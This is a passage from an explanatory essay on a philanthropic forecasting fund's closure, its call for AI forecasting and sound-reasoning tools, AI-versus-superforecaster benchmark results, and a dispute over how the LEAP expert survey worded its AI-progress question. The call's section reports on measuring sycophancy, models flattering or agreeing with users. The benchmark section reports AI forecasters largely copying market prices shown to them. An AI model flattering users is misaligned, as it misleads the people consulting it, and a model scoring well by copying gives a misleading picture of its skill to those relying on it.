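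In the discussion of Abramovitch's post, Eva Vivalt, whose Social Science Prediction Platform collects forecasts of research results, made a more concrete proposal. She suggested identifying the parts of a large organisation's budget that forecasts inform, then estimating how much they change spending there. She was also working on a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions. A trial could compare similar decision-makers with and without forecasts, so it would not have to rely on people's memories of what changed their minds.

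A simpler method would be for decision-makers to write down, before they see a forecast, what they intend to do and what probability would change their minds. The funder in the earlier example would write "fund, unless the chance is below 25%". Coefficient Giving was well placed to try this, because its grantmakers already recorded predictions about their grants. Prieto's 2022 report examined how accurate those predictions were, but their accuracy doesn't show whether forecasts changed any grants.

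Even a good test of this kind could miss some benefits. The Founders Pledge staff member doubted that any important institution would act differently on a forecast of 65% than on one of 63%. But while investigating a grant to start a forecasting practice at a security think tank, the same person found that almost everyone consulted valued the process more than the numbers, because it made people choose useful questions and bring out important disagreements. If they are right, forecasting might improve a decision even if no particular forecast changed it, and researchers would have to compare whole decisions made with and without the process.

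### The closure

In early 2026, the Forecasting Fund was still inviting proposals for AI forecasting and reasoning tools, on which it planned to spend around $8–10 million. Tereick reminded people on the forum to apply before the 6 February deadline. On 25 February, Coefficient Giving updated its *Request for Proposals* to announce that the fund was winding down. The organisation would still evaluate the proposals it had received, but expected to support fewer than planned.

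The fund became inactive on 30 March, just over two years after its launch and well short of the five to ten years Tereick had mentioned. Coefficient Giving said it would keep making "key forecasting grants" through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI. Neither notice gives a reason for the closure.

There is no public evidence that the critics influenced the decision. Abramovitch's 2026 post can't have prompted it, because commenters were already discussing the closure as a past event. Moving forecasting grants into an AI fund fits Lifland's view that they should compete with AI safety work, but it also fits an ordinary reorganisation.

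Some grantees lost support. Sempere (2026), in *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme*, disclosed that a grant related to his forecasting newsletter would not be renewed. He also wrote that prediction markets have struggled to connect to real decisions and risk turning into casinos. Abramovitch welcomed the programme's closure but expected Coefficient Giving to still make at least $5 million of forecasting grants in 2026 or 2027.

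## What AI changes about forecasting, and how to survey experts on AI

"AI for Forecasting and Sound Reasoning", written mainly by Tereick and Javier Prieto, was an $8–10 million call for proposals that the Forecasting Fund ran in its last months. Coefficient Giving expected typical grants of $100,000 to $1 million for projects lasting six months to two years, but it began winding down the fund before it had finished evaluating the proposals.

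The organisation's page for the call does not list any winning projects. The fund's earlier grant to FutureSearch gives some idea of what the fund wanted, because it was for work on automatic question generation, which the call lists as an example.

### What the call asked for

Half of the call was for AI that makes forecasts more accurate or more relevant. The most obvious example is an AI forecaster, a system that takes a question like those on public forecasting platforms and returns a probability. Other tools would do only part of the work. A question-decomposition tool, for instance, would break a vague question, such as "What will be the overall effect of X?", into measurable quantities that people or machines can forecast.

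Tereick and Prieto called a forecast "relevant" if it helps somebody decide what to do. They conceded that most people learn nothing about how to act when a candidate's chance of winning an election rises from 45% to 60%. They preferred forecasts of what would happen under a particular policy, such as the level of emissions under a carbon tax of a given size. This preference partly answers the critics who had responded "so what?" to a forecast about Vladimir Putin's hold on power.

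The other half, on sound reasoning, concerned AI models that people consult about important decisions. Researchers could test whether a model's confidence in its claims is well calibrated. To test its consistency, they could reword a question with a political slant and see whether the answer changes. They could also measure sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them. Or they could ask a model to justify an answer, then change the factor it cited and see whether the answer changes. Tereick and Prieto were less sure of their plans for this half and expected to fund fewer projects in it.

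AI companies have far more money than the fund did, so the call explains what work they would probably leave undone. Companies have a strong incentive to stop their models inventing court cases, because customers notice, but subtler errors and biases may never hurt sales. Sycophancy is the most convincing example, since users often like a model that agrees with them. A company that trains for user satisfaction could make the problem worse.

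The argument gives less reason to fund AI forecasters, because customers will pay for accuracy. By mid-2026, several startups were competing with Google DeepMind and xAI to produce the best forecasts. Charitable money had a clearer role in measuring the results, because the companies had less incentive to pay for a neutral test that might show their competitors were more accurate.

In the call, Tereick and Prieto also addressed the worry that such projects might speed up AI development, for example by producing useful training data. They thought the net effect was more likely to be good because the sums were modest, the projects would apply existing models without fundamentally improving them, and the resulting tools should make AI more transparent and better calibrated. The modest sums are a weak argument, since they limit the good the grants could do as much as the harm. The choice of projects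 matters more. Tereick and Prieto avoided rewarding deceptive abilities, but they invited large sets of questions for training AI forecasters, which are close to the kind of training data that raised the worry.

### How good AI forecasters have become

Tereick and Prieto expected AI to match or beat top superforecasters "soon", and wrote that general AI models might reach superforecaster level before 2030, even without special training or a system designed for forecasting. They based this on a trend in which models trained with more computing power got better Brier scores. At the time, models at about the level of OpenAI's GPT-4o matched average human forecasters but not the best ones.

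One test of the prediction is ForecastBench, a benchmark run by FRI and funded by Open Philanthropy. It asks about events that have not happened yet, so a model can't have seen the answers in training. According to Epoch AI, some questions come from prediction platforms, and a program generates others from databases of things like share prices. In the original paper, *ForecastBench* (2024), expert forecasters beat the best model.

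The gap then closed quickly. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reports that around March 2026 superforecasters still led the best AI by 80.3 to 75.8 on questions from prediction platforms. On that scale, a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always answers 50% scores 50. By July, a system from the startup Cassi AI had moved slightly ahead of superforecasters on these questions. Several systems were also statistically level with superforecasters overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

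In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objected that the superforecasters had answered in July 2024, mostly working alone and with little chance to update. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake, but its point about old answers is sound. FRI uses a statistical adjustment to compare forecasts made two years apart, and acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. It planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026.

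Good Judgment also suspected the AI systems of copying. On questions from prediction platforms, ForecastBench shows them the current market price, and the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. An analysis called *The copier line* found that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the price they were shown, and that none demonstrably did better. A good score on these questions may therefore show little more than an ability to copy the market price, which doesn't help a decision-maker whose question has no market. The database questions have no price to copy, and 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on them in preliminary results in July. But those questions suit machines, because looking up a lot of data helps to answer them.

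Metaculus runs a fairer contest called FutureEval, in which professional forecasters and AI bots compete on new questions each season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average score per question of a team of bots against a team of professionals. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals won.

| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
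| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest gap is so small that chance could easily explain it. Individual professionals still had some advantage, since four of the ten beat every bot. The result also depends on using good bots, because a team of all 274 entrants scored −12.08, far worse than the ten best.

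The Metaculus Cup is open to anyone, and Metaculus (2026) releases new topical questions for it every week. Each season has about fifty questions, according to Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, which also notes that an AI from the startup Preseen came third in spring 2026. An AI won the Cup for the first time that September, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). With so few questions, the winner of any one season needs some luck. The top ten is more telling, and AI systems held five of those places in late August, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). De Neufville, who works with Preseen, now thinks the best models are close to the best people on social and political questions, though a year earlier he had written that they could not compete.

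On questions like these, the best AI systems were roughly level with top human forecasters more than three years before 2030. Tereick and Prieto were right about the direction and, if anything, underestimated the speed. But their prediction was about general models, and most of the leading systems are specialised. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a simpler bot built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a news search tool would have ranked 33rd among 1,130 people in the spring 2026 Cup. But it would also have ranked 33rd among the 54 who answered most of the questions, which puts it in the lower half of the serious competitors. In November 2026, Alexander estimated that general models were about six months behind the specialised ones and would match top humans by the end of the year.

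He also thinks researchers now need to find out how far this success extends to other kinds of question. These include conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Conditional forecasts are close to the policy forecasts that Tereick and Prieto most wanted, but they are harder to score, because a forecast of what would follow a Democratic victory can't be checked if the Democrats lose.

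### What the LEAP survey asked

Tereick also took part in a dispute over how to find out what experts expect from AI. FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry, policy specialists and superforecasters. Its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), found that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence.

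One question described three scenarios for how AI might develop by the end of 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI is a capable assistant that writes good literature reviews and handles about half of eight-hour freelance software jobs, but rarely solves difficult problems in a new way. In the "rapid" scenario, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks and develops new cancer cures by itself. The "moderate" scenario lies in between. The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it.

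The survey asked experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as "best matching" the general level of progress. The average answers were 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. FRI published these as the chances that experts gave to the two scenarios, though the survey had not asked how likely each scenario was.

Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, made three criticisms, some of which she added to her post later. She wrote that FRI had dropped the words "best matching" when it reported the results, and that it had treated a predicted share of panelists as a probability. She also wrote that the question might have anchored respondents towards expecting too much progress, because even the slow scenario involved a lot of progress and there was no slower option.

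### Why a share of panelists is not a probability

The blogger titotal took up the second criticism and explained it in detail. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be rapid. If it is, she expects 90% of the panel to say so. If it isn't, she expects 20% to say so anyway, because people will disagree about what has happened. The share she should predict is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

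Reading her answer as a probability would make her seem much more confident of rapid progress than she is. Another expert who believes that the panelists will choose at random among the three scenarios should answer 33% whatever he thinks about AI. The predicted share equals an expert's probability only under special conditions, for example if the expert is sure that the whole panel will agree and be right.

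Tereick's academic work relies on the same distinction, since the surprisingly popular rule and the Bayesian market both depend on separating people's own beliefs from their predictions about others.

FRI asked about the panel because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, in which case nobody could score the answers to a direct question. A vote of the panel gives a definite result. FRI also argued that asking experts about their peers stops a stubborn person from repeating a personal view. titotal accepted that some questions should be scoreable, but suggested also asking experts for their own probabilities.

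By 2 December 2025, FRI had corrected the report. It now says the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, maintained the mistake had no large effect on the main findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal agreed that it did not invalidate the rest of the report, but pointed out that few of the report's 18 questions were about AI progress in general.

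The correction makes the sentence accurate, but it doesn't establish how respondents understood the question. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel who also worked for FRI, admitted that he had misunderstood it. If others did too, the 23% mixes predicted shares with ordinary probabilities, and nobody can separate them now.

A later LEAP question avoids part of the problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the spring 2026 survey asked for the probability that more than half of the panelists would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The survey defined AGI as affordable AI that outperforms leading professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The median expert answered 80%. This answer is a real probability, but it combines a view about AI with a view about the panel.

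### Tereick's defence, and the question of anchoring

Tereick defended the survey in the comments on Bouchard's post. He disclosed that he had recommended a major grant to FRI that year and had discussed LEAP with its staff several times. He therefore had reason to want the project to succeed.

He had three arguments. First, "best matching" covered outcomes below the slow scenario, since slow would still be the closest of the three. Second, other questions in the survey allowed very low answers, so strong anchoring should have produced a visible mismatch between those answers and the scenario answers. Third, respondents expected only 28% of the panel to choose slow, which suggested most of them did not see it as a very high bar.

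The first argument shows that a sceptic could give a sensible answer, but it doesn't rule out anchoring, which can affect people who understand a question well. The second is better, but Bouchard replied that the other questions were hard to compare with the scenarios one by one, and Tereick accepted this as fair. The third is the weakest, because the average answers left about 49% for the moderate scenario, which one would expect whether the experts believed in moderate progress or assumed that the middle option was the normal one.

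Bouchard argued that researchers can detect such an effect only by asking the question in at least two ways. She cited an AI Impacts survey in which researchers gave a 50% chance of very powerful AI by 2047 or by 2116, depending on whether the question described AI that could do all "tasks" or all "occupations". In a 2023 FRI survey, the median estimate of the risk of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning.

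Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the LEAP report, replied that the extinction example reflected a particular difficulty with very small probabilities. That distinction is reasonable, and one can also argue that automating every task differs from automating every occupation. So neither example shows that the LEAP question was biased, or by how much. FRI could find out by giving a random half of the panel a version with a fourth scenario in which AI barely improves. Murphy said LEAP was already testing for framing effects and would publish more about them.

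Tereick conceded that the question could have been phrased better, perhaps with an option for progress slower than all three scenarios. He also called FRI's summary of the results "slightly inaccurate", but didn't think this was a big issue. He understated the error, because the summary reported a different quantity from the one the survey had asked about.

### How close the "slow" scenario already was

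A disagreement about AI itself lay behind the argument about wording. Bouchard thought the slow scenario described something at or near AGI. She later put the chance of AI having those capabilities by the end of 2030 at well below 1 in 1,000. Tereick was surprised and wrote that most of the capabilities seemed "pretty close to what we already have in 2025". He read the scenario as describing AI that does some of the tasks in various jobs without replacing the workers.

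The survey set a higher standard than a successful demonstration. AI had to do a task about as reliably as a professional, for no more than the professional would be paid for the same amount of time.

Tereick was somewhat early on software. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks they can complete by how long a human expert would need. In April 2026, the best model could do tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success, so the November 2025 models were probably some way from eight-hour jobs. But FRI reports that the figure had risen to 3 hours and 6 minutes by 8 May, and stronger models have come out since. The scenario requires only about 50% success, though on eight-hour jobs. METR's tasks are not freelance jobs with real clients, but 2030 now looks like a late date for this item.

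In research, AI has already gone beyond the scenario in which it rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems. De Neufville says he changed his mind about AI forecasters partly because AI can solve important open problems in mathematics.

Two other items in the scenario need little or no progress. One is factory machines doing precise, repetitive work such as moving silicon wafers, which chip factories automated long ago. The other, that no car will be able to drive itself everywhere in all conditions, is a limit on progress.

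Bouchard's best evidence concerns household robots. In late 2025, forecasters on Metaculus didn't expect a reliable, general household robot until mid-2032, and a Morgan Stanley analyst known for optimism about robotics thought one was about a decade away. However, the slow scenario only requires robots in some modern homes to make coffee and load and unload a dishwasher, more slowly than most people and with occasional human help. A 2032 forecast for a general robot is compatible with reaching this easier goal by 2030.

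The remaining items include AI producing songs as good as a major label's, writing respectable short stories, planning and booking family holidays, and resolving customer complaints without human help. Neither Tereick nor Bouchard offered measurements for these. Murphy said some panelists thought the slow scenario had already been achieved, which another commenter found hard to believe. FRI had tried a version of the question with a section on current capabilities, but Murphy noted that longer surveys have drawbacks. Without that section, two experts who expected the same amount of progress could give different answers because they disagreed about what AI could do in 2025.
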